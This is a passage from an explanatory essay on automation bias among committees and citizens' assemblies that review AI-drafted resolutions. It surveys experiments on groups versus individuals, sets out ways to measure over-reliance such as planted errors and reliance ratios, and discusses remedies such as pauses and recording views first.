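Suppose a draft resolution contains a fault, and each of five committee members has a 20 per cent chance of noticing it when they read the draft. If they read independently, the probability that all five miss it is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the committee catches the fault about 67 per cent of the time. That falls to 20 per cent if four of them leave the checking to the fifth, and to zero if each of the five leaves it to someone else.

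A committee of five could still catch more faults than one careful reader even if its members read somewhat less carefully in company. If each member has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing the fault, the committee catches it 41 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the careful reader. Each member's chance would have to drop to about 4 per cent before the five together did no better than one person reading alone.

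The assumption that members read independently matters more. If one fault in five is obvious to every member and the other four are too subtle for any of them, each member still catches 20 per cent of faults. The committee also catches only 20 per cent, because its members all catch the same ones. Members with the same training, or the same trust in the drafting software, could easily miss the same faults.

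Whoever notices the fault must also persuade the others. With five independent readers, exactly one notices it 41 per cent of the time, and three or more do so only about 6 per cent of the time. If committee members took a majority vote without talking, and each objected only to faults they had noticed, they would therefore reject the faulty text less often than one person deciding alone. The group can catch the fault 67 per cent of the time only if a lone objector speaks up and the others listen. In Tromsø, for example, the person who questioned the sources got no proper response.

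### Groups that had an aid to follow

Skitka's report to NASA describes a second experiment, which tested whether a second crew member prevents automation bias. Earlier research gave her reason to expect either result, because people in some studies performed better when others were present, while people in other studies made less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment she cites, by Harkins and Szymanski (1989), people watched a screen for brief flashes, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

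Skitka's team recruited 144 students. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. They flew four simulated flights with the same kind of computer aid as in the first experiment, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

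On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Working with a second person did not significantly change either number. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published version of the experiment, concluded that teams and individuals were equally likely to make either type of error.

The second student added little compared with what two independent observers would achieve. Someone who misses an average of 1.85 events out of six misses each one with a probability of about 0.31. If two such people watched independently, and either could alert the other, both would miss an event about 10 per cent of the time, so the pair would miss about 0.6 of the six events. By the same reasoning, the pair would follow about 1.8 wrong instructions instead of 3.25. With 48 crews of each kind, the study would probably have detected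 differences that large.

The reason the pairs did no better is less clear. Co-pilots may have relied on the pilot to watch the gauges, but they may also have been busy with their sums. A gauge also stayed in the red for only ten seconds, and a co-pilot who noticed had to speak up before it returned to normal. A committee with a week to read a draft has more time to talk, although its members also have other work to do.

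The experimenters told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must, and half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither the stricter wording nor the prompt significantly reduced errors. Students whose training explained omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

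A parallel experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center used real pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in their crews. But all the pilots flew in pairs, so the experiment could not show whether a pilot alone would have done worse.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals on a very different task, in which they used an AI model's recommendations to assess whether defendants were likely to reoffend. The groups followed the model more often than the individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Following it more when it is right is useful, but a group that also follows it more when it is wrong has become more compliant without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

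Some results favoured groups. Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation. Their decisions were also fairer by the standard of accuracy equality, which requires decisions to be equally accurate for different groups of defendants. But groups were more willing than individuals to credit the AI for correct decisions. They may have seen the decisions as partly the AI's, which would give them less reason to check them. Chiang (2024) later studied whether an AI devil's advocate could help groups use such recommendations more appropriately.

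### Groups that questioned what they read

Groups have done better when asked to find AI-written text. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems*, hired 49 freelancers fluent in English. Each read 14 three-paragraph news articles and tried to identify the one paragraph in each that a language model had written. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The freelancers then met online in 20 groups of two or three, discussed the same articles and answered again. Ten groups also had a chatbot that asked questions, such as why someone had ruled out a paragraph, but never suggested an answer.

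| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Groups without the chatbot | 45.8% | 54.8% |
| Groups with the chatbot | 48.9% | 57.4% |

Both sets of groups improved by about nine percentage points, and the difference between them after discussion was not statistically significant. Some participants called the chatbot redundant because their group was already reasoning well. In groups that did not improve, the chatbot often interrupted after members had agreed, or members ignored it.

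Part of the improvement after discussion may come from a second look at the articles, since everyone saw them twice and nobody answered twice alone. Participants did tell the researchers that a "second pair of eyes" helped them notice odd patterns, which supports the idea that discussion also helped.

Even if discussion produced the whole gain, the groups used only some of what their members knew. If members' first answers had been independent and anyone with the right answer had always convinced the others, accuracy after discussion would have been nearly 80 per cent, given how often people were right alone. It was about 56 per cent, a little over a quarter of the way from the individual score to that ceiling. The true ceiling was probably lower, because members would tend to get the same difficult articles wrong. Still, members who had the right answer must often have not mentioned it or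 failed to convince the others.

Agreement was also a poor guide to whether a group was right. Members could each submit their own answer, yet groups with the chatbot were unanimous 95 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for groups without it. Only 57 per cent of answers in the chatbot groups were correct, so these groups must have been unanimous and wrong on roughly a third of the articles or more. Lee and colleagues found that unanimous groups tended to perform better, but the chatbot raised agreement without clearly improving accuracy. A committee's unanimous vote for an AI-drafted clause could mislead in the same way.

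This experiment tested people's ability to detect AI text, not their willingness to defer to it. Participants knew that one paragraph in three came from a machine, and they were paid to look for it. An ordinary committee doesn't know whether a draft contains anything to find. Identifying a paragraph as machine-written also doesn't show whether its claims are true. The machine-written paragraphs came from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, which are much weaker than current models, so the task would probably be harder today.

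A student assembly on campus sustainability provides some evidence of groups questioning AI text they were free to adopt. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) gave the 19 students a tool meant to represent absent people. In four small groups, the students spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed their conversation. A language model, GPT-4o, then invented three people with a stake in the decision, such as a local shop owner or a maintenance worker. The students chose one, and the model wrote that person's objections to what the students had said, points they had missed and a question for the panel.

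The students liked the objections and missing points, which one described as "blind spots on demand". They were less impressed by the AI's questions, which some found too general or already covered by their own. They put fewer than half of these to the panel, even counting the ones they reworded, including several about the cost of green policies to small businesses.

The students also raised the risk of over-reliance themselves. One warned that the tool might "actually stifle diverse voices in citizen's assemblies" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting the people concerned. This student was questioning whether the tool should be used to represent absent people at all, not just the wording of a particular question. This objection and the rejected questions are good evidence that at least some of the students scrutinised what they were given.

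Fulay and Roy had no comparison group of students working alone, so their study does not show that being in a group made the students more critical. The students were also relatively well informed about AI, and they mainly judged whether a question was useful to them. They could not tell whether a real shop owner would have asked it, and the researchers did not consult any shop owners.

The tool could help a group avoid omission errors by raising concerns that its members have overlooked. It could also cause new ones if members assume that its three invented people represent everyone who matters. For example, rejecting a vague question from the invented shop owner does not help a student notice that the tool left out a bus driver.

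### What might explain the difference

The groups that questioned AI text had formed their own views first. Lee's participants had each chosen a paragraph before they met, so they saw any disagreement as soon as they compared answers. The students in the assembly had already spent half an hour on their own questions, so they could tell that some of the AI's were redundant. In the flight simulator, by contrast, the aid's announcement reached both students just as they needed to act. Once everyone has read the same suggestion, their errors are less likely to be independent, so five readers have less of an advantage over one.

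Being able to check an answer helps only if someone does it. The students knew the simulator's gauges were always right, yet they still followed more than half of the wrong instructions. It may matter more whether a person who has found a fault can easily show it to the others. Someone who spots an abrupt change of topic in a news article can point to the sentence, but someone who doubts a prediction about a defendant has nothing comparable to point to, because nobody will know for months or years whether it was right. When members cannot settle a disagreement, the machine's recommendation may look like a neutral way to decide, which could explain why Chiang's groups relied on it more.

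The same difference should apply to faults in a draft. One member can search for an invented study, find nothing and convince the whole committee in a minute. Showing that a deadline is unworkable takes longer, and the others may think the objector is being pessimistic. It can be harder still to show that a draft misstates one member's view, since she may be the only person who knows. Having more members is therefore most likely to help a group catch false statements, provided that somebody looks them up.

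Responsibility for checking also varied between the studies. Lee's participants each submitted their own answer, so nobody could leave the task entirely to the others. The assembly's facilitators asked students to discuss whether to include each AI-generated question, and questions that nobody supported were left off the list. Skitka's pairs were told that both students were responsible for monitoring, but this was evidently not enough to ensure good monitoring, at least when one of them was doing arithmetic. Each student may have assumed that the other was watching.

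The social risk of objecting may also have mattered. The students could reject a question from an imaginary shop owner without offending anyone in the room. Objecting without giving offense was harder for the PolicyPad experts, who rarely challenged one another.

These explanations are tentative because the studies differed in many ways, including task, time available and group size. None of them gave the same faulty draft to both individuals and groups and also varied whether group members read it alone first. Among the studies where people could follow an aid without checking it, the crew experiment is the best controlled, and it found no benefit from a second person. But its pairs had seconds to act and no draft to discuss, so it is weaker evidence about committees than about cockpit crews.

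## How to measure automation bias in a deliberation

Skitka's team could count how often students followed wrong instructions because the researchers had chosen those instructions in advance. After a committee adopts an AI-drafted resolution, an observer may have the votes, the edits and a log of how long members had the page open, but usually doesn't know which clauses were faulty. These records give some evidence of how members treated the draft, but each can mislead. They also wouldn't show whether a member's opinion shifted without the member accepting any of the AI's text, as happened with users of the writing assistants.

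### Votes and edits

The acceptance rate shows how much of a draft survived, but only if the reader knows what it is a share of. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York City whose software drafted replies to patients. They used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. But the software drafted a reply to every message, and staff never answered 80 per cent of the messages. If the figure covers every draft, staff used a draft in nearly every reply they sent. If it covers only the messages they answered, they used a draft in about one reply in five. The same ambiguity arises when an assembly runs out of time after voting on 25 of 40 clauses, because its acceptance rate could be a share of either number.

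Even a well-defined acceptance rate doesn't measure whether people were right to accept. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight recorded how often people agreed with the AI, and eight recorded how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither number measures appropriate reliance. The PolicyPad experts' 100 per cent acceptance rate doesn't measure it either.

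Researchers often measure editing by edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or substituted to turn the draft into the final text. This doesn't measure how much the meaning changed. Deleting "not" from a clause reverses its meaning but changes only four characters, including the space, while tidying a preamble may change several hundred. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes a similar criticism of the scores used to compare medical notes, which typically rate a whole note without showing what content changed.

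People also edit for reasons unrelated to errors. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked 297 people with a background in computer science to improve abstracts for an imaginary conference, with a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted one chosen at random. Humans had written some of the abstracts and GPT-4o the others, but only some participants knew which were which. Those who did not know edited the AI abstracts less, often because they found them more readable. Among those who knew, the difference disappeared, mainly because they edited the human abstracts less. Reviewers accepted both kinds about equally often. A light edit may therefore reflect smooth prose, respect for the writer, or a draft that needed little work.

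### Reading time and recall

A draft with 40 clauses of about 60 words each has about 2,400 words, which take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A member who approves all 40 clauses three minutes after first seeing the draft cannot have read it properly. A longer time doesn't show that a member read the draft, because they may have left the page open for half an hour while doing something else. A member who studied a printed copy the night before may also need only seconds to vote after opening the page.

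Longer reading times don't necessarily indicate scrutiny either. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients. Doctors with access to AI drafts spent significantly more time reading and no less time replying. The increase could simply be the time it took to read the drafts.

Some passages should take longer to check than others. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, respondents verified 70 per cent of AI-drafted content on average. The survey could not distinguish experienced users who skimmed only the safe passages from complacent users who skimmed regardless of risk. Measuring the time spent on each clause would help distinguish them, if someone had decided beforehand which clauses most needed checking.

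In a recall test, members say what a clause commits the group to without looking at the draft. For the mental health chatbot, a question might be, "Under the policy you adopted, what must the chatbot do if a user mentions suicide at three in the morning?" A member who can't answer soon after voting for the clause probably didn't think much about its effects. It is better to ask about obligations than exact wording, and to include an obligation the draft doesn't contain to help detect guessing. Recall shows only that a member absorbed the clause. A member could accurately recite a clause promising legal confidentiality without having considered whether the promise was true.

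### Two assemblies with the same acceptance rate

Ordinary records don't identify the errors in a draft, but organisers can plant errors on purpose so that they know where to find them. Suppose two citizens' assemblies vote on the same 40 AI-drafted clauses, 10 of which contain a planted error. Nobody may edit the clauses, so "accepted" means adopted word for word.

| | Assembly A | Assembly B |
|---|---|---|
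| Sound clauses accepted | 30 of 30 (100%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Faulty clauses accepted | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| All clauses accepted | 36 of 40 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Gap between sound and faulty | 40 points | 0 points |

The assemblies have identical acceptance rates, but A's members could partly tell sound clauses from faulty ones. B's members would have produced the same result by rejecting four clauses at random. If every sound clause deserved to pass, A made six mistakes and B made twelve, including the rejection of three sound clauses.

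If the assemblies could edit, the organisers would have to check whether each error remained in the final text. A plain acceptance rate would count a faulty clause as a failure even if the assembly had corrected it before adopting it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates two sources of loss. People can follow the advice too often or too rarely overall, or they can fail to tell when it is better than their own judgement and when it is worse. Both assemblies accepted six clauses too many overall, so they differ in how well they told these cases apart.

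A single score for appropriate reliance can improve even when people get no better at catching the AI's errors. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice improved the score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference small enough to be chance.

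Ten faulty clauses don't allow much precision. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit a result reasonably well. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of clauses and *z* is 1.96, Wilson's method puts the limits at

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The interval for assembly A's 6 out of 10 runs from 31 to 83 per cent, and the interval for assembly B's 9 out of 10 runs from 60 to 98 per cent, so the two overlap considerably. If the two assemblies were equally likely to accept a faulty clause, a difference of three or more would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time.

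The gap within each assembly is somewhat more informative. Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson limits, gives A's gap of 40 points an interval of 14 to 69 points, so A's members almost certainly distinguished between the clauses. B's gap of zero has an interval of −18 to 31 points. B's members may have been unable to spot the faults, or they may have had a modest ability that ten clauses were too few to reveal.

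With 100 faulty clauses and the same percentages, the intervals would shrink to 50–69 per cent for A and 83–94 per cent for B, but no assembly would review that many clauses. Counting members' individual votes would not solve the problem. If 100 members vote on ten faulty clauses, they produce 1,000 votes, but those votes still concern only ten faults, some of which may be unusually easy to spot, and members influence one another. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges chose 1,999 times which of two texts a human had written, and the interval is only about four points wide, from 44 to 48 per cent. That calculation treats every choice as independent, which would be a poor assumption for people who have spent a weekend discussing the same draft. It would be better to repeat the test with several assemblies and different faults.

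### The same clauses under a human label

Even a gap of exactly zero would not show that B's members had automation bias, because they might approve nine in ten faulty clauses whoever wrote them. Officials in Tromsø, for example, seem to have let through human errors as well as the machine's. To test whether people defer to AI in particular, organisers can randomly assign them to groups, give every group the same clauses, and tell some groups that an AI system drafted them and others that a human official did.

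If groups accept 90 per cent of the faulty clauses under both the AI label and the human label, the problem is general leniency. If they accept 90 per cent under the AI label and 50 per cent under the human label, the AI label has added 40 percentage points, and automation bias is a likely explanation. But with only one group per label and ten faulty clauses, a difference of nine to five would arise by chance about one time in seven.

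Experiments of this type have had mixed results. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite early work by Dijkstra and colleagues in which people agreed more with the same argument on a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a "human". But *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* compared an algorithm's prediction with an equivalent one from a human expert and found no evidence of automation bias, first with 605 participants in the Netherlands and then with 904.

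An experiment with teachers in Greece may help explain why results vary. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave more than 1,300 teachers a piece of student work, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a suggested score of five out of ten. The score was always wrong, since some of the work deserved an eight and some a two. When the score was too low, teachers' final grades were 22 per cent further from the correct one if they believed the score came from AI rather than a colleague. When it was too high, the supposed source made no significant difference. Teachers seem to have taken a harsh score as a sign that the AI was competent, even though they rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague.

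Organisers should plant some faulty clauses that are too strict and some that are too lax, because a test with only strict errors could show a strong label effect while one with only lax errors could show none. They should also examine each member's results separately, because some members may defer to AI while others penalise it, and an average could hide both.

The comparison isolates the effect of what people believe about a draft's origin, since both groups read the same text. It doesn't measure the effect of the prose itself. If fluent writing makes readers careless, it does so under either label. Measuring that effect would require a second draft actually written by a person.

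If an official revises an AI draft before members see it, the labels "drafted with AI" and "prepared by the secretariat" are both true, so organisers can give each group a different label without lying. Each label leaves out part of how the text was produced, and the organisers must tell each group the rest afterwards.

### Who changed their mind

A member may accept a false clause because she already believed it. In that case, the draft confirms her mistake but does not lead her away from a correct view. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) devised two ratios that exclude such cases. As Raees and Papangelis explain, both ratios use only cases in which a person's first judgement differed from the advice.

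Relative AI reliance measures how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice:

(times wrong at first, given correct advice, and switched to it) / (times wrong at first and given correct advice).

Relative self-reliance measures how often people who were right at first keep their view against wrong advice:

(times right at first, given wrong advice, and kept own view) / (times right at first and given wrong advice).

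Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and an ideal reader would score 1 on each. A reader who always defers to the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance but 0 on relative self-reliance, so the two ratios should be reported together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based only on features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A researcher who reported only one ratio could have concluded either that the examples helped or that they did harm, depending on the ratio chosen.

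Suppose a member of Assembly B votes on a draft exactly as her assembly does. Before she sees the text, the organisers ask her 40 factual questions, one for each clause, such as whether the law protects conversations with a chatbot the same way it protects therapy sessions.

On the 30 questions where the draft is sound, her first answer is right 18 times and wrong 12 times. She switches to the draft's answer in 9 of those 12 cases, which gives a relative AI reliance of 0.75. On the 10 questions where the draft is faulty, her first answer contains the same mistake 6 times and is right 4 times. She switches to the draft's answer in 3 of those 4 cases and keeps her own in 1, which gives a relative self-reliance of 0.25.

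She accepted nine faulty clauses, but she gave up a correct answer for the draft's in only three of them. In the other six she lacked the relevant knowledge, as she would have with a human draft. It is more worrying that when she disagreed with the draft, she switched to its answer three times out of four, whether it was right or wrong. Four cases are far too few to judge one person, so organisers would have to pool results from many members and publish the counts behind each ratio.

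Measuring automation bias requires recording people's judgements before they see the draft. Without that record, researchers can't tell whether someone who accepted a fault in the draft had thought differently beforehand. Asking people afterwards what they used to think is unreliable, since Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistants affected even people's memories of their earlier opinions. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for a decision first and let them revise it after seeing the advice.

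Asking first affects the results, because the questions tell members which facts to look out for, and some people will defend an answer simply because they gave it. The ratios therefore apply to readers who are better prepared than usual. Organisers could ask only half the members, chosen at random, and see whether the rest accept more of the faults.

The ratios also don't show why a member gave way. Organisers can separate the weak form of automation bias from the strong one if the software records whether she opened the annex that contradicts a clause, and she privately notes any doubts before voting. Even then, a member who noted the contradiction and still voted for the clause may just have wanted the meeting to end, and the organisers would have to ask her.

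### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well expert readers catch errors in AI-drafted prose. They recruited 20 practising primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. In a simulation, each doctor reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each reply before "sending" it.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four replies that contained errors. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

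In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI-generated replies. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty replies, and only one doctor dealt with all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis.

Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 65 per cent missed each error, so at least 20 per cent must have edited the reply but left the error in. An observer who treated any edit as a sign of scrutiny would have counted these doctors as careful.

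The doctors' opinions of the drafts were also a poor guide. After a simulation in which most of them sent a patient dangerous advice, 95 per cent called the drafts helpful, 90 per cent trustworthy and 75 per cent safe to use.

Twenty doctors are a small sample. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from 43 to 82 per cent. All 20 worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft, or would have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug when writing from scratch. Biro and colleagues suggest automation bias as one cause of the missed errors, along with fatigue and seeing what one expects. They also point out that most of the drafts were sound, which may have made the doctors less vigilant.

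An experiment on mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, supports this last idea, though it did not test it separately. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent.

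The doctors had the relevant expertise, the drafts were fluent and mostly sound, and a faulty reply looked much like a good one. These conditions also apply to a drafting committee, so members who are satisfied with their software could easily miss errors in the same way. In the mammogram experiment, the position of the faults also mattered. Members who find an error in clause 2 will read clause 3 differently, so organisers should place the errors at random and vary their order between groups.

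The simulation's miss rate should not be applied to deliberation. Each doctor worked alone on short replies, while a committee may spend an hour on one clause, and any member can object aloud. The researchers also had a right answer for every message, which a deliberation may not have. Doctors might also pay closer attention when the patients are real. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that, in pilots with real messages, doctors made little use of the drafts and nearly all the drafts needed edits. This suggests that the doctors were more cautious than those in the simulation, but their edits, like those in the simulation, may have left errors.

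### When a clause has no right answer

Many of an assembly's decisions are about values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that research on reliance has mostly examined how accurate advice is, whereas personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. A researcher can't plant an error in a clause that sets the voting age at 16, because accepting the clause isn't a mistake.

Organisers can still plant errors of fact or fidelity in the same document. They could change a cost in clause 14 so that it contradicts the budget in the annex, or cite a law for something it doesn't require. To test fidelity, they could write "the assembly agreed" where the minutes record a vote of 52 to 48. Either kind of error can go in a clause about a divisive issue, and supporters and opponents of the policy should both be able to notice it.

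*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used a procedure that organisers could borrow, although its reviewers were AI models. The researchers made small substitutions in scientific manuscripts so that a number contradicted a table, a conclusion reversed a finding stated elsewhere, or a description contradicted its figure. They also checked that a reviewer could detect each error. Organisers of an assembly could ask a few independent readers to search for the planted errors using only the materials that members will have. If these readers can't find an error even when they know it is there, organisers can't conclude anything about a member's scrutiny when she misses it. The same readers should check the clauses without planted errors, since the AI system may have added mistakes of its own.

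Omissions need to be measured separately from wrong statements. Organisers can plant an omission by removing from the draft an objection that the minutes record. According to *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, omissions may be particularly hard to spot, so a combined miss rate would depend mostly on how many errors of each kind the organisers had planted.

The count of sound clauses is still hard to interpret because members' values affect it. Assembly B rejected three of them, perhaps because its members disliked the policies, which they were entitled to do. Organisers can allow for this by writing two versions of each test clause, one with an error and one without but otherwise identical, and randomly assigning each version to a different group. Dislike of the policy then affects both versions about equally, and the difference in acceptance shows how much the error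 mattered to readers.

This procedure measures how well people catch provable errors. Members who spot a wrong date or a misreported vote may still be swayed by a slant in the arguments.

Planting errors in a draft also raises an ethical concern, because assembly members vote in good faith and the result may affect the public. Organisers must therefore disclose every planted error and remove it before the group adopts anything. It is safest to run the test on a practice document. If organisers use the real draft, someone independent should hold a list of the errors from the start. After the test vote, organisers should show members each false statement beside its correction, reveal anything they withheld about who wrote the draft, and discard the votes on the faulty versions. Members then need time to discuss the corrected text and vote again, because some may have based their arguments on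 a false figure.

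## Ways to reduce automation bias

Organisers can try to reduce automation bias before members see a draft, while the AI system is writing it, when members review it and when they adopt it. Warnings did not help users of writing assistants, so most other remedies change what people do. Researchers have tested several of these, but mainly with people classifying images or predicting outcomes. No published experiment seems to have tested whether any of them helps a group find planted errors in an AI-drafted text.

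### Recording a view before the draft appears

A member who writes down her own view before reading an AI draft can notice where the draft contradicts it. If she reads the draft first, its answer may become her starting point. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI system's recommendation only after deciding on their own.

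However, practice at working alone does not seem to be enough. In an experiment reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 197 people judged whether simulated tissue samples showed a fictitious disease. A sample counted as diseased if most of its cells were a certain colour. A simulated AI labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled those with one particular mix of colours. Half the participants classified 40 samples alone before they received the AI's advice on another 40. They got 7 per cent of the samples with that mix wrong when they worked alone and 37 per cent wrong with the AI's advice, the same error rate as people who had the AI from the start.

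Vicente and Matute expected the unassisted practice to protect people. But participants practised on different samples from those they later judged with the AI, so its advice never contradicted an answer they had already given. The result suggests that a training day without AI would do little for an assembly. Members might still benefit from writing down their views on the question the draft answers, since Buçinca and colleagues tested something closer to this and found that it helped.

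The participants who started with the AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers switched it off, getting 33 per cent of samples of the same kind wrong. So if members read a draft before organisers ask for their views, some may repeat the views in it and believe they are their own.

Asking people to write down their views first takes time and may harden their opinions. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), some participants spent seven minutes before a group discussion writing about their view of a policy, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Their positions became slightly more extreme than those of people who watched an unrelated video (*d* = 0.14), and their discussions were no better. They also rated their understanding of the policy lower. Being less sure of their understanding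 might lead people to read a draft more carefully, or to defer to it more readily.

### Having the AI ask questions or write several drafts

Li and colleagues were mainly interested in a chatbot that asked people questions and left the thinking to them. They randomly assigned 1,173 people in the United States to the video, the writing exercise or a seven-minute conversation with the chatbot. The participants then discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, in 391 groups of three. The chatbot's instructions were to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences, and have people look up facts for themselves.

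The researchers scored each discussion on the Discourse Quality Index, which measures, among other things, how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher than the video groups (*d* = 0.31) and the writing groups (*d* = 0.27). About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed about the policy, while groups whose members agreed scored about the same however they had prepared.

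The same language model ran the chatbot and produced the scores, so it may have favoured the style of reasoning that its own questions encouraged. Li and colleagues report that its scores agreed well with a second model's and with human checks of 108 messages. The questions may also have steered people. About 30 per cent of the chatbot's users changed their rating of the policy before the discussion began, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end, though, opinions had moved by a similar amount in all three conditions, so the chatbot seems to have made some of the change happen earlier.

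This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on groups. But the participants had no draft to accept or reject, so we don't yet know whether examining their assumptions would lead members to examine a drafted clause as well. The results also come from a chatbot that its designers had carefully restricted, whereas an ordinary assistant would probably start supplying arguments if asked about facial recognition.

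The AI can also write several competing drafts. If one version requires the operator of a mental health chatbot to report incidents every month and another does not mention reporting, members can see a choice that a single draft would have hidden. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments ranked several statements, but the researchers did not test whether ranking made participants read more carefully.

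The main drawback is that three drafts take about three times as long to read as one. If the same model writes them all from the same comments, they may also share an omission, and members who have argued over which version is best could easily feel that they have scrutinised all of them. The ballot should at least include "none of these".

### Pauses and required objections

At the review stage, organisers can make it harder for members to agree at once. Doctors already use "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people as they make a decision and prompt them to think analytically. Examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative.

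Buçinca and colleagues tested three such interruptions with 199 people online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was wrong about one meal in four. Some people saw its suggestion and a short explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

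| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the interruptions recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by having its help, but interrupted people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. The three interruptions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a pause.

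Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the interruptions also led people to reject good advice. Since the AI was right about three quarters of the meals, the averages imply that people judged those meals correctly about 72 per cent of the time without an interruption and 67 per cent with one. This estimate is rough, and the difference could be chance. If the same changes applied to a draft with 36 sound clauses and 4 faulty ones, members would correctly judge less than one more faulty clause and misjudge nearly two more sound ones. The interruptions could still be worthwhile, because an assembly can restore a sound clause later, while adopting a faulty clause may do harm.

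People found the designs with interruptions more complex, but their dislike was mild. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they averaged 3.6 out of 5 with an interruption and 3.8 without, and the difference was not significant. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so organisers should not choose a procedure by asking members which they enjoyed most.

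Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the interruptions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share of answers with both ingredients correct rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy it, but only from 3 to 6 per cent among the others. The two groups gained about equally on the easier first choice. A pause may therefore help most members spot a wrong date, but do less to help those who dislike complicated problems work out how two clauses interact.

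Nobody in this experiment worked in a group or read a draft. In an assembly, a 30-second pause before each of 40 votes would add 20 minutes. Organisers could instead require each member to write one objection to a clause before voting on it, which is harder to do passively. Some members would write anything to meet the requirement, and others might persuade themselves that a sound clause was bad. This is probably best saved for the clauses that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

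### AI critics

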